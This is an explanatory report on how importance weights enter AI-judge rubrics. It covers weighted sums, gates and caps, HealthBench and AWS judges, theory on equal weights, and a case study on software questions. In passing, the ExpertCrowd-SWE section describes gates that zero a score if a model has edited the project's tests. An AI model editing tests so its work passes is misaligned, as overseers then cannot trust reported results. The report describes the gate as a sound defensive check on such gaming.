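# Importance Weights in the Prompts of AI Judges: Methods and Evidence

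## How a judge grades with criteria, and where weights can enter

An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares answers, usually from other language models. Developers rely on judges when no program can check an answer, such as advice to a worried parent, which can be right in one respect and badly wrong in another. To keep the grading consistent, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria that each state one requirement for a good answer. An importance weight is a number or label that sets how much a criterion should count. Without weights, a small omission can lower an answer's grade as much as a dangerous mistake.

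Studies of these weights have examined whether weights improve grading, whether a judge follows the weights in its prompt, and whether weighted grades come closer to human ones. These are separate questions, since a judge could follow its weights exactly and still disagree with most physicians because someone chose the weights badly.

Suppose a parent writes: "My daughter is eight and has a fever. Can I give her aspirin?" A model replies that a low dose of aspirin will bring the fever down, that the girl should drink plenty, and that she should see a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days. Doctors advise against aspirin for feverish children because of its link with Reye's syndrome, a rare and serious illness of the brain and liver. A rubric for this question might have three criteria: the answer warns against aspirin, says when to see a doctor, and recommends fluids. The judge's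 decision on one criterion is a verdict. Here the verdicts are "not met", "met" and "met". The overall score is the single grade for the whole answer, and it depends on how the verdicts are combined.

In holistic scoring, the judge sees the whole list of criteria and returns one overall score, without a separate verdict on each criterion. Developers also use this method to produce rewards in training. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source grading framework, prefer to send the judge each criterion in a separate request. They reason that a judge assessing several qualities at once tends to mix them up, so a fluent answer also gets good marks for accuracy.

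### The scoring formula

Once there are separate verdicts, the usual way to combine them is a weighted sum. In the notation of *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), for a rubric of K criteria,

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_K v_K

where each verdict v is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The weights w are never negative and add up to one, so the score lies between 0 and 1. If the aspirin warning has weight 0.7, the advice on seeing a doctor 0.2 and the fluids 0.1, the answer to the parent scores 0.3.

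The weights don't have to start as fractions. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, divides the weights its annotators assigned by their total, so weights of 7, 2 and 1 would again give 0.3. It then averages the task scores equally, so a task with thirty criteria counts as much as one with five.

The word "unweighted" causes trouble here, because people use it for two different things. It can mean equal weights, where every w in the formula is 1/K. The aspirin answer then scores 2/3, or 0.67, since it meets two criteria out of three. Strictly speaking this formula does have weights, and rather opinionated ones: a reminder to drink water counts exactly as much as a warning against a harmful drug. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) describes 1/K as the typical choice in existing rubric judges. (It counts the medical benchmark HealthBench among its examples, which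 is a mistake, since HealthBench gives its criteria different points.)

"Unweighted" can also describe a prompt that lists the criteria and asks for an overall score without mentioning importance. There is no reason to think the judge then weights the criteria equally. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgeProfile*, a study from Meta, that such a rubric leaves the judge to decide how much each criterion matters and what to do when criteria conflict. The judge might well give the aspirin answer a score close to zero because of its dangerous advice, without being told to. An experiment that adds weights to this kind of prompt therefore compares them with whatever priorities the judge already had. An equal-weight formula is a much cruder baseline, so a gain over one is poor evidence for a gain over the other.

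### Three places for the weights

The most direct method is in-prompt weighting: write the weights into the prompt and let the judge combine the criteria itself. For the parent's question, the prompt could read:

> Below are a parent's question and an answer to it. Grade the answer from 0 to 100 against the following criteria. The percentages show how much each one should count.
>
> Warns against giving aspirin to a child: 70%
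>
> Says when to see a doctor: 20%
>
> Recommends fluids: 10%
>
> Return one overall score.

Weights can be written as percentages, points or tiers. AWS's *Rubric-Based Evaluation*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, has an example rubric for a science-teaching assistant in which engagement makes up 15% of the mark. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) uses points in its rubric for a request to return data as JSON, with 3 points if the output parses, 2 for the right keys, 2 for the right data types and 1 for leaving out surrounding commentary. The *Hitchhikers Guide* also lists "miscalibrated weighting" as a rubric fault, meaning that the points do not match what the request makes important. With tiers, the prompt might label the aspirin warning "critical" and the fluids "trivial", much as a case study on software questions, discussed later, sorts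 facts into three tiers. Tiers are easier for people to assign than percentages, but they don't specify how many trivial items make up for one critical failure.

External weighting moves the arithmetic out of the judge. The judge returns a verdict on each criterion, and a program computes

0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3

The percentages are the same as in the prompt above, but the two methods can give different grades. The program will return 0.3 every time it gets these verdicts. The judge that read the prompt may return 30, 55, or 5, and we can't tell whether it used the percentages without further tests. The judge can also give the answer zero because dangerous advice outweighs everything else, whereas a weighted sum always adds 0.3 for the advice about doctors and fluids. Whether this is a defect depends on whether the grade was meant to be a weighted sum.

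Both methods need somebody to choose the weights. The remaining option is to fit the weights to human labels by looking for those that best reproduce grades people have already given. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a simple case. A dataset of 1,240 student answers to four college chemistry questions came with teaching assistants' scores and 27 criteria, but no weights. Least-squares regression on the scores gave weights close to whole numbers, and for three of the four questions the fit explained at least 98.5% of the variation. The assistants had evidently used a points scheme, which the regression recovered.

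Fitting is harder when the graders have no scheme. In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) had a judge answer nine questions about each dialogue with an IT-help assistant, on matters such as naturalness, conciseness and citation quality. They then trained a small neural network to predict from the judge's answers how satisfied a particular human annotator would be. Some of the network's parameters are specific to individual annotators, so it can learn that one cares more about brevity than another. The network's typical error was below 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 4, about half that of the judge's uncorrected rating. Such a network can also learn ways of combining the answers that a weighted sum cannot express.

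Cao and colleagues used a weighted sum on a much larger scale. They had 21 judges compare pairs of answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness, and fitted one weight per attribute to reference labels stating which answer was better. On pairs not used in the fitting, the weighted sum agreed with the labels 71.97% of the time on average, compared with 66.48% for a judge's single overall choice. One dataset with unusually predictable labels inflated the result, and without it the gain was 3.99 percentage points. Only some of the reference labels came from people; the rest came from AI systems or benchmark rules. Some of the improvement may also come from asking about each attribute separately rather than from the weights.

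### Two systems in use

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known benchmark with weighted criteria. AI companies now report its results in the documents they publish with new models (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *HealthBench-Psych*). Physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for its 5,000 health conversations, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, quote one criterion that gives an answer 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another that deducts 8 points for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. In the large part of the benchmark that they used, about 30% of the criteria described content to avoid.

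The formula changes slightly when some criteria have negative points. HealthBench adds up the points of all the criteria that an answer meets, including the negative ones, and divides by the total of the positive points alone. The documentation for Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the benchmark for open-source testing software, gives an example about a woman with diabetes who is afraid of starting insulin. Four positive criteria are worth 5, 7, 6 and 4 points, for a total of 22. An answer that meets all four and triggers neither of the two penalties scores 22/22, or 1. If it had also invented clinical information, at −8 points, its score would have dropped to 14/22, or 0.64. A single answer can score below zero, although the average over all conversations cannot.

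This is external weighting, since the judge marks one criterion at a time as "met" or "not met" and a program computes the sum. The judge may still see the points. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, uses a translation of the official grading prompt that shows each criterion with its points. The points are irrelevant to whether a criterion is met, but a visible "−8" could still sway the verdict. When Hisada and colleagues graded identical answers under the original and adapted rubrics, verdicts flipped on 51.8% of the criteria whose points had changed, against 7.3% of those where neither the text nor the points had changed. However, the adaptation changed the points of only 14 criteria, and changes in their wording may account for the flips.

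The points physicians assign can also be wrong. Hisada and colleagues found a HealthBench criterion that deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions, and a rubric that both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for the same advice to stop a medication. They attribute contradictions like the second to several physicians writing criteria for one conversation without reconciling them.

Amazon's rubric judge receives a prompt and two responses, writes a rubric for that prompt without human criteria, and assigns weights that sum to one (Amazon, 2026). It then scores both responses on every criterion, either as true or false or on a scale from 1 to 5. According to the product's documentation, AWS's *Rubric Based Judge*, software converts a scale score s to (s − 1)/4, multiplies it by the weight and adds up the results.

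In Amazon's example about explaining photosynthesis, the judge gave completeness a weight of 0.5, clarity 0.3 and accuracy 0.2. Response A scored 2, 3 and 4 on these criteria, and response B scored 5 on all three. The documented formula gives A a total of 0.425 and B a total of 1. Amazon prints 0.225 for A and does not explain the difference, which might come from averaging over two runs with the responses in opposite order. The weights are also debatable, because many teachers would hesitate to make accuracy the least important quality of a scientific explanation.

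The discrepancy does not change the winner, because AWS takes the verdict from a preference that the judge gives separately and describes the weighted scores as a tool for inspection. That preference may or may not reflect the weights the judge generates. Users who want the weights to decide can drop the criteria they find irrelevant and recompute the result without running the judge again. Amazon reports that the new judge beats its predecessor on six benchmarks, with a rise from 0.51 to 0.76 on JudgeBench. That gain cannot be credited to the weights, since the predecessor did not generate a rubric and, in AWS's sample configurations, runs on a different underlying model.

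### Human grades as the standard

To test these methods, researchers usually compare the judge's decisions with people's. The agreement rate is the share of graded answers on which the judge and a human give the same decision. When they grade each criterion separately, it is the share of verdicts on which they agree. Preference accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which the method picks the answer labeled "better". Suppose a second model only tells the parent not to give aspirin, and a physician prefers its answer to the original one. A method gets this pair right if it ranks the second answer higher. Guessing would get 50% of pairs right. Amazon also reports a stricter count, which credits the judge only if it picks the human's choice whichever response is shown first.

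Human grades are an imperfect standard because people disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians and found that they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases that several of them had graded. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed on borderline ones. The identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so very little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. In the Japanese adaptation, two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of the items they both graded.

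A judge can therefore agree with physicians about as well as they agree with each other and still get a score that looks mediocre. Agnoli and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the standard HealthBench judge, on 3,000 physician-graded examples. On a measure that counts "met" and "not met" verdicts equally and has a maximum of 1, it scored 0.707 against physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another. Once a judge reaches that level, better weights can do little to raise its agreement with any single physician. Averaging several graders, or having them discuss their differences, gives a steadier target.

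These medical comparisons concern verdicts, and a judge can give good verdicts even if a criterion worth 7 points should have been worth 3. People may disagree even more about importance than about verdicts. Cao and colleagues asked seven people to compare pairs of answers, including 21 pairs chosen because AI judges disagreed about them. On those 21 pairs, the raters agreed 92.8% of the time about individual attributes, such as which answer was more specific, but only 57.6% of the time about which answer was better overall. The sample is tiny and deliberately difficult, but the gap is what one would expect if people see the same qualities and weigh them differently. If so, an overall human grade already includes the grader's own weights.

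## Theory: when equal weights put the worse answer first, and when weights hardly matter

People who grade an answer usually give the most credit for what matters most. An equal-weight formula cannot do this, so it sometimes scores an answer higher that almost any human grader would reject. *Not All Criteria Matter* gives a deliberately simple example in which someone asks for the capital of France. One answer is Paris. The other has the wrong city but includes a heading and a friendly closing, so it scores higher with equal weights.

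Suppose a judge scores answers on four criteria. The essential one is that the answer is correct, and the three minor ones are that it has a heading, a friendly closing and a source. Answer A is correct but meets none of the minor criteria. Answer B is wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, each criterion is worth a quarter of the score, so A gets 0.25 and B gets 0.50.

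If correctness counts double, the weights are 2, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 5, and the answers tie at 2/5, or 0.40. If it counts triple, A wins by 3/6 to 2/6, or 0.50 to 0.33.

To find the general threshold, suppose the essential criterion counts w times as much as each minor one. A meets the essential criterion and a of the minor ones, while B fails the essential criterion and meets b of the minor ones. Both scores have the same denominator, so A comes first exactly when

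w + a > b, that is, when w > b − a

In the example, b − a is 2, so the answers tied when correctness counted double. In the worst case, a correct answer meets none of the n minor criteria and a wrong answer meets all of them, so w must be greater than n to rank the correct answer first. If the minor criteria differ in weight, the essential criterion must outweigh all of them together, so it needs more than half of the total weight. This is hard to meet in a long rubric. HealthBench's scale stops at 10 points, so ten one-point criteria can cancel out even its most important criterion.

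How often equal weights fail to put the correct answer first depends on the answers. Suppose we compare many correct answers with many wrong ones, and every answer meets each minor criterion half the time, independently of everything else. Each pair then has 64 equally likely combinations of minor verdicts, which we count to get the last two columns below.

| Weight of correctness (minor criteria = 1) | Score of A | Score of B | Pairs with the wrong answer first | Tied pairs |
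|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 11% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0% | 2% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0% | 0% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first doubling. In a short rubric like this one, a rough weight does nearly as well as a carefully chosen one.

Equal weights can also put the worse answer first when several criteria overlap. In another example from *Not All Criteria Matter*, an answer that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours loses to a less informative one because the latter's recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria. Suppose the rubric asks for the benefits, the drawbacks, a recommendation, a clear position and a definite conclusion. The last three are nearly the same. An answer that only makes a recommendation scores 3/5, and one that only explains the benefits and drawbacks scores 2/5. If we merge the three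 overlapping criteria into one, the scores become 1/3 and 2/3, and the order reverses.

Rating the importance of each criterion separately will not fix this. A careful annotator might give moderate weights to the recommendation, the position and the conclusion, and each weight would look reasonable, but the formula would still count one property three times. The rubric writer has to merge the criteria or split a single weight between them.

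### Compensation and gates

Answer B made up for a wrong answer with a heading and a closing. Making up for a failed important criterion by meeting less important ones is called compensation. Every weighted sum allows it, and often it is what we want. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares two applicants for graduate school, one with a higher admissions test score and the other with better college grades. Most people would agree that a strength in one should make up for a weakness in the other, and the only question is by how much. But it would be odd to let a heading make up for naming the wrong city.

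A larger weight on one criterion makes it harder for the others to compensate for a failure on it, but they still can in part. With a weight of 4 for correctness, no wrong answer can beat a correct one in the four-criterion rubric, but a wrong answer that meets the three minor criteria still scores 3/7, or 0.43. This does no harm if we only want to pick the better of two answers. But if we average scores over a benchmark, a model that gets every answer wrong and meets the minor criteria each time will also score 0.43. Raising the weight of correctness to 97 would cut that score to 0.03, but each minor criterion would then be worth only 0.01, and all correct answers would score almost the same.

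A gate solves the problem differently. It is a pass-or-fail condition outside the sum, and an answer that fails it scores zero. The minor criteria can then keep whatever weights suit the comparison of correct answers. Correctness must still carry weight in the sum as well as act as a gate. Otherwise answer A passes the gate but scores zero because it has no extras, and it ties with B, which fails the gate.

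Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a benchmark of 100 software engineering tasks, use gates together with a milder rule that they call a blocker. A blocker is a criterion that an answer must pass to get a high score. The score is

- 0, if any gate fails;
- the weighted sum or a fixed cap, whichever is lower, if a blocker fails;
- the weighted sum, otherwise.

The cap might be 0.60. Typical gates require that the project's own tests still pass and that the model has not edited them.

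A cap limits compensation, but it may not put the answers in the right order. With equal weights, answer B scored 0.50 and answer A scored 0.25, so a cap of 0.60 would not change B's score and A would still lose. To ensure the right order, the cap has to be lower than the score of any answer that passes the blocker.

The results from Vrdoljak and colleagues show why the benchmark gives partial credit instead of grading every task as pass or fail. Four of the seven models they tested earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, so strict grading would have made them look almost the same. Partial credit spread their scores from 32.2% to 40.0% and put one model clearly ahead of the other three. The benchmark uses gates in only 14 tasks.

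Its gates are also safer than most, because nearly all of its checks are programs, and AI judges control just 0.85% of the total weight. A gate increases the effect of a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of correct answers, a gate gives each of those answers zero. In an equal-weight sum of four criteria, the same mistake would lower each answer's score by 0.25.

There is some evidence that explicit rules of this kind help AI judges. In *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns each rubric into a small program before seeing any answers. The judge then grades each dimension, and the program combines the grades, applying a cap or a veto if necessary. For example, it might combine accuracy and completeness, then apply a safety cap so that later credit can't raise the score above the cap. On four datasets with reference scores from 1 to 5, this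 method matched the exact score 0.62 to 6.75 percentage points more often than a conventional judge prompt did. It also beat a weighted sum on all four.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of the gates, because the program can also change other parts of the aggregation. The results are also weaker for ranking than for exact scores. On three of the four datasets, at least one simpler method had a higher rank correlation with the reference scores. This report later covers the results of training experiments that also tried grouped pass-or-fail criteria.

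### Pairs that no weights can reorder

The examples so far all involve a conflict, since each answer meets a criterion that the other fails. Without a conflict, weights cannot reverse the order. The difference between two scores is

score(A) − score(B) = w₁(v₁ᴬ − v₁ᴮ) + … + w_K(v_Kᴬ − v_Kᴮ)

If A is at least as good as B on every criterion, none of these terms is negative, so non-negative weights can change the size of the gap but cannot put B ahead.

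Dawes describes a political dispute that was settled using equal weights. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, and civil liberties groups objected. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on those aims. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight the aims, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. The winning bullet was more likely than the old one to stop an attacker and less likely to cause serious injury, so that comparison did not depend on the weights. Dawes notes that all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet in this way, and any weighting rule would have picked one of the eight. The choice among those eight did depend on the weights.

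Conflicts become more common as rubrics get longer. If each of two answers has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of K criteria, the chance that weights cannot reverse their order is 2(3/4)^K − (1/2)^K. This is 57% for four criteria and 11% for ten.

Independence is a pessimistic assumption, though. A model that is strong in a subject tends to give answers that are accurate, complete and clear, while a weak model's answers tend to fail in several ways. When good qualities occur together, there are fewer conflicts for the weights to resolve.

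### Correlated criteria

We can put a number on this by asking how strongly two weighted sums of the same verdicts correlate. A correlation of 1 means that they rank all answers identically. Suppose that every criterion has the same spread and that every pair of criteria has the same correlation r. For one set of weights a and another set b, the correlation between the two overall scores is

[(1 − r)Σaᵢbᵢ + r(Σaᵢ)(Σbᵢ)] / √{[(1 − r)Σaᵢ² + r(Σaᵢ)²] × [(1 − r)Σbᵢ² + r(Σbᵢ)²]}

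For the four-criterion rubric, we can compare equal weights (1, 1, 1, 1) with a triple weight on correctness (3, 1, 1, 1). Here Σaᵢbᵢ is 6, the weights sum to 4 and 6, and their squares sum to 4 and 12. If the criteria are uncorrelated, the formula gives a correlation of 6/√48, or 0.87. The table also estimates the share of answer pairs that the two sets of weights would put in opposite orders. These estimates assume bell-shaped scores, for which the share is the arccosine of the correlation divided by π.

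| Correlation between criteria | Correlation between the two overall scores | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.71 | 25% |
| 0 | 0.87 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 0.996 | 3% |

Tripling the most important weight therefore makes little difference when scores on the criteria rise and fall together. The choice of weights matters more when answers that score well on one criterion tend to score poorly on another, as in the top row. Thoroughness and brevity can conflict in this way. The measured correlations between judges' criterion scores, discussed later, suggest which rows are realistic.

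Psychologists worked this out long before there were AI judges. Dawes credits the statistician Samuel Wilks with showing in 1938 that different weighted sums of positively correlated variables tend to agree. Even for two uncorrelated variables X and Y, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. In *Differential Weighting* (1970), a review of research on test scoring, Wang and Stanley concluded that the gains from unequal weights were often too small to justify the work, especially for individual test items.

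Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models: It Don't Make No Nevermind*, went further. Wainer considered an outcome that depends on several independent predictors, measured on a common scale and oriented so that higher values predict a higher outcome. If their true coefficients lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, replacing them all with 0.5 loses only about 2% of the outcome's variance per predictor. (The paper gives half that figure because its calculation does not divide by the width of the interval.) This is the loss compared with knowing the best weights; when we have to estimate them from data, equal weights can predict better because they cannot fit the noise in a small sample.

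Dawes reports such a case, where the task was to predict the first-year grades of 90 graduate students from ten pieces of information about them. Human judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Regression weights reached 0.57 on students not used to fit them, and equal weights reached 0.60. Dawes suggests that fitted weights need as many as 15 or 20 observations per predictor before they beat equal ones. For a rubric with ten criteria, that means 150 to 200 human-graded answers, and a benchmark with a new rubric for every question will rarely have that many per question.

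A recent study of AI-written rubrics offers similar evidence. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only how a formula combined them. Neither a different weighting scheme nor a hierarchy of criteria consistently improved on the baseline, which already weighted each criterion by an importance score from 1 to 5. The result therefore does not show that equal weights would have done as well.

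I would hesitate to apply the psychologists' conclusion directly to grading.

Wainer's advice is for people "interested solely in prediction", who use each variable as an imperfect clue to something else. For the question about France, correctness is most of what quality means, rather than a clue to it. Scores can also correlate highly across thousands of answers despite a few serious reversals, one of which may put a dangerous medical answer ahead of a better one.

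### Stated and effective weights

A criterion's stated weight is the weight written in the rubric. Its effective weight is its actual influence on the scores, which depends on both the stated weight and how much the criterion's verdicts vary across answers. If every answer meets a criterion, it adds the same amount to every score and does not affect the ranking, however large its stated weight.

For uncorrelated criteria, a simple measure of effective weight is the stated weight times the standard deviation of the verdicts. If a share p of answers meets a criterion, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Suppose 98% of answers name the right capital and half have a heading. The standard deviation is then 0.14 for correctness and 0.5 for the heading. Even with triple the heading's stated weight, correctness has an effective weight of only 3 × 0.14, or 0.42, compared with 0.5 for the heading.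 Most of the differences between scores would then come from extras. This is likely to happen to any benchmark as models improve and nearly all of them meet its essential criteria.

Dawes recommends putting variables on a common scale before adding them up. That makes sense for admissions, where test scores run into the hundreds and college grades stop at 4, so grades would barely affect a raw sum. It makes less sense for a rubric, because dividing each verdict by its standard deviation would make the penalty for an error depend on how rare the error is. A wrong answer about France should lose the same credit whether 2% or 50% of other answers are wrong.

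The judge's reliability also matters. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure it with a criterion's "reward gain", which is the judge's average score for answers that truly meet the criterion minus its average score for answers that do not. They show that a criterion's influence on the expected score is its stated weight times its reward gain.

Suppose a judge marks 90% of correct answers as correct, but also 50% of wrong ones, and never makes a mistake about headings and closings. Its gain is 0.4 on correctness and 1 on each of the other two. In the four-criterion example, the triple weight on correctness then gives A an average advantage of 3 × 0.4, or 1.2, while the extras give B an advantage of 2. B is ahead again, with an average score of 0.58 to A's 0.45. The threshold for the essential weight rises from 2 to 2/0.4, or 5. Essential criteria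 are often harder to check than the others, so weights chosen for a perfect judge may be too small for a real one.

Fan and colleagues used the language model Mistral-7B as a judge and took its confidence in "yes" over "no" as the score. Gains varied widely between criteria, averaging about 22 with a standard deviation of about 9. Even with equal stated weights, a criterion whose gain was one standard deviation above the average would therefore count about two and a half times as much as one whose gain was one standard deviation below.

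Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale the scores so that all criteria had the same gain, but this correction made the rankings worse. On one dataset, the share of answer groups in entirely the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. However, the "right order" in this experiment ranked answers only by how many criteria they met, so the result doesn't show whether the judge ranked essential failures correctly.

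### When the weights are wrong

Unequal weights help only if they are roughly right. Suppose the rubric on France gives the heading a weight of 3 and everything else a weight of 1. The correct answer then scores 1/6 (0.17) and the wrong one scores 4/6 (0.67), which is a worse result than equal weights give.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* proposes ways to detect such mistakes before anyone uses a rubric. A five-member panel votes on whether each criterion is essential to the task. *Ordering calibration* is the rank correlation between the weights and the panel's votes. It is 1 if the two orders match and negative if less essential criteria tend to get more weight.

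*Failure score retention* is the share of the full score that an answer keeps when it fails one core criterion and meets all the others. A criterion is "core" if most of the panel considers it essential. If there are several core criteria, the measure uses the one whose failure lowers the score least. With only positive weights, retention equals 1 minus that criterion's share of the total weight. In the rubric on France, where correctness is the only core criterion, retention is 0.75 with equal weights and 0.50 with a triple weight on correctness.

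The *Hitchhikers Guide* applied these measures to 60 rubrics that human experts had written for professional and computer-terminal tasks. In 12 of them the panel's votes did not distinguish between the criteria, so ordering calibration was scored for the other 48. It averaged 0.195 and was negative in 10. Average retention across all 60 rubrics was 0.95, so an answer could typically fail a core criterion and lose only 5% of the score.

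These findings need some care because the panel's votes came from GPT-5.5, which invented five expert personas for each task, such as an emergency medical director and a cardiologist. The 10 negative results are therefore disagreements between human experts and a language model, and the model may be wrong. Five yes-or-no votes also give only a coarse ranking, so a slightly negative correlation could easily be due to chance.

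Retention is high partly because the rubrics are long. If a rubric has 20 core criteria and nothing else, at least one of them must be worth 5% or less, so retention cannot be below 0.95 under any positive weights. High retention in such a rubric is therefore a poor reason to call the weights wrong, but it does show that a weighted sum cannot penalize every failure heavily when a long list of requirements are all essential. Neither measure accounts for gates, which could make each of those failures count.

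The measures do respond to deliberately bad weights. In 35 of the rubrics, the researchers moved weight from core criteria to less essential ones without changing the wording. At the mildest setting, the core criteria's share of the total weight fell from 72% to 47%, and average ordering calibration fell from 0.19 to −0.52. Retention was much less sensitive, rising only from 0.956 to 0.974. Of 17 other quality measures, 16 did not change because they depend only on the criteria, not the weights. A careful review of a rubric's wording can therefore miss weights that reward the wrong things.

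## A case study with human-checked answers to software questions

Only an experiment can show whether in-prompt weighting brings a judge's grades closer to human ones. Xie, Gwizdz and Feng (2025) ran one in *Prompting a Weighting Mechanism into LLM-as-a-Judge in Two-Step*, using questions about the software of Databricks, a data and AI company. Two of the three work there, though they describe the research as separate from their jobs.

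Some judges compare an answer with a reference answer, a correct answer that someone prepared in advance. Reference answers often contain details the user never asked about, and Xie and colleagues argue that these judges are too strict when an answer leaves those details out. In their example, a judge rejects an answer over a software release date although the user wanted to know about a feature. They don't report how often this happened, and the one question they print in full doesn't show the problem. In it, a user asks for the syntax of a function called schema_of_csv, and the answer matches the reference almost word for word.

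The complaint is still plausible. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, studied short factual questions and found that a judge with reference answers in its prompt rejected about 20% of the correct answers but accepted only about 3% of the wrong ones. The judge usually went wrong because the reference list left out acceptable answers. Xie and colleagues worry instead about references that contain too much, but in both cases the judge sticks too closely to the reference.

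### Three kinds of fact and six steps

Xie and colleagues treat grading as a check on facts, where a fact is any verifiable piece of information in an answer. They define three kinds:

- A critical fact directly addresses the user's question, and an answer without it is much weaker.
- A supporting fact adds context or clarification but is not strictly necessary for correctness.
- A trivial fact is an optional detail, and leaving it out costs nothing.

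Suppose a user asks how to run a notebook, a document that contains code, every night. The reference answer reads: "Click Schedule and choose Every day. You need permission to create jobs. This feature arrived in March 2023." The first sentence is a critical fact, the second a supporting fact and the third a trivial one. A model answers: "Click Schedule and choose Every day. You'll need permission to create jobs. You can also get an email if a run fails." (All of this is invented.) The procedure has six steps:

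1. *Compare the responses.* The judge compares the factual content of the two texts. Only the reference has the date, and only the answer mentions the email.
2. *Check which facts are included.* The judge identifies the critical and supporting facts in the reference and looks for them in the answer. Both are there.
3. *Allow additional facts.* The email costs the answer nothing.
4. *Tolerate omissions.* Nor does the missing date.
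5. *Generate the metrics.* The judge reports how similar the two texts are in meaning, the share of facts that match, and the number of missed facts of each kind. Here the answer matches two facts out of three and misses no critical fact, no supporting fact and one trivial fact. The judge also gives a final score between 0 and 1 and an explanation.
6. *Output the results.* The judge returns all of this as JSON, a text format that programs can read.

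The paper has no formula for the final score. The judge could give this answer a 1, since its only omission is trivial, or it could copy the share of matching facts and give it 0.67. If the answer also left out the permission, which is a supporting fact, scores of 0.8 and 0.3 would both be defensible. Supporting facts are by definition not necessary for correctness, but according to the prompt an answer should not miss any.

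There is also no stated cutoff for turning the score into an accept-or-reject decision, although an agreement rate needs one. The choice could matter a good deal, because picking the cutoff that best matched the human decisions would inflate the agreement rate.

### What the prompt leaves out

Xie and colleagues print the prompt the judges received in an appendix. It is shorter than the six steps, with five rules and an output template. It contains no numerical weights and does not define the three kinds of fact.

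Under the prompt's rules, an answer should not miss any critical or supporting facts but can miss trivial ones. In effect, the prompt has two tiers of importance, because the rules make no distinction between critical and supporting facts. The experiment tests whether it helps to tell a judge to forgive trivial omissions. It provides little evidence about finer degrees of importance, such as whether a judge would count one fact three times as much as another.

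The prompt also omits the user's question, although the standard procedure described in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gives the judge the question, the reference and the answer. The omission is awkward for this method because whether a fact is critical depends on the question. The reference about notebooks could have been written for a user who asked when scheduling became available. The date would then be the critical fact, and a judge that saw only the reference and the answer might well not penalize an answer that omitted it. Many reference answers restate the question, as the one about schema_of_csv does, so a judge can often infer what the user wanted.

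Even with the question, judges may not agree on which facts are critical. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had language models sort facts from medical consultations into nearly the same three kinds: critical, supporting and peripheral. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Two leading models reached only 0.177 without written definitions, while two models given a written rubric reached 0.662. The two comparisons used different models and different facts, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference. Two clinicians also used the rubric to grade 32 findings, and 25 of their grades matched the existing ones exactly, while the rest were one level off.

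This suggests a cheap improvement to the prompt, since Xie and colleagues had already written definitions and could have pasted them in.

The rule on additional facts also has a gap, because neither the six steps nor the prompt requires those facts to be true. The six steps do specify *relevant* facts, but the prompt omits that word. If the answer about notebooks had invented a button, it would have broken none of the five rules unless the reference contradicted it. A judge might still penalize the invention, but only by applying priorities that the prompt doesn't state.

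### The experiment

The test set consists of 192 questions about Databricks documentation, each with a human-curated reference answer. For each question, a retrieval system looked up passages in the documentation, and the language model Llama 3 70B wrote a response from them. The questions averaged 21 words and the responses averaged 139.

A customized version of GPT-4o first graded the answers without the new prompt, and then five other judges graded them with it. The paper calls this a two-step method, but the new prompt does not include the first judge's verdict, so anyone could use the second step alone. In the experiment, the first step mainly provides a baseline.

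The outcome measure is the rate of agreement with human decisions. Every reported rate corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 192, so we can recover the counts. The 95% intervals below use the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions.

| Judge | Agreement rate | Answers (of 192) | Approximate 95% interval | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customized GPT-4o, without the new prompt | 85.9% | 165 | 80–90% | – |
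| GPT-4o | 94.3% | 181 | 90–97% | +16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 170 | 83–92% | +5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.1% | 171 | 84–93% | +6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 93.8% | 180 | 89–96% | +15 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 95.8% | 184 | 92–98% | +19 |

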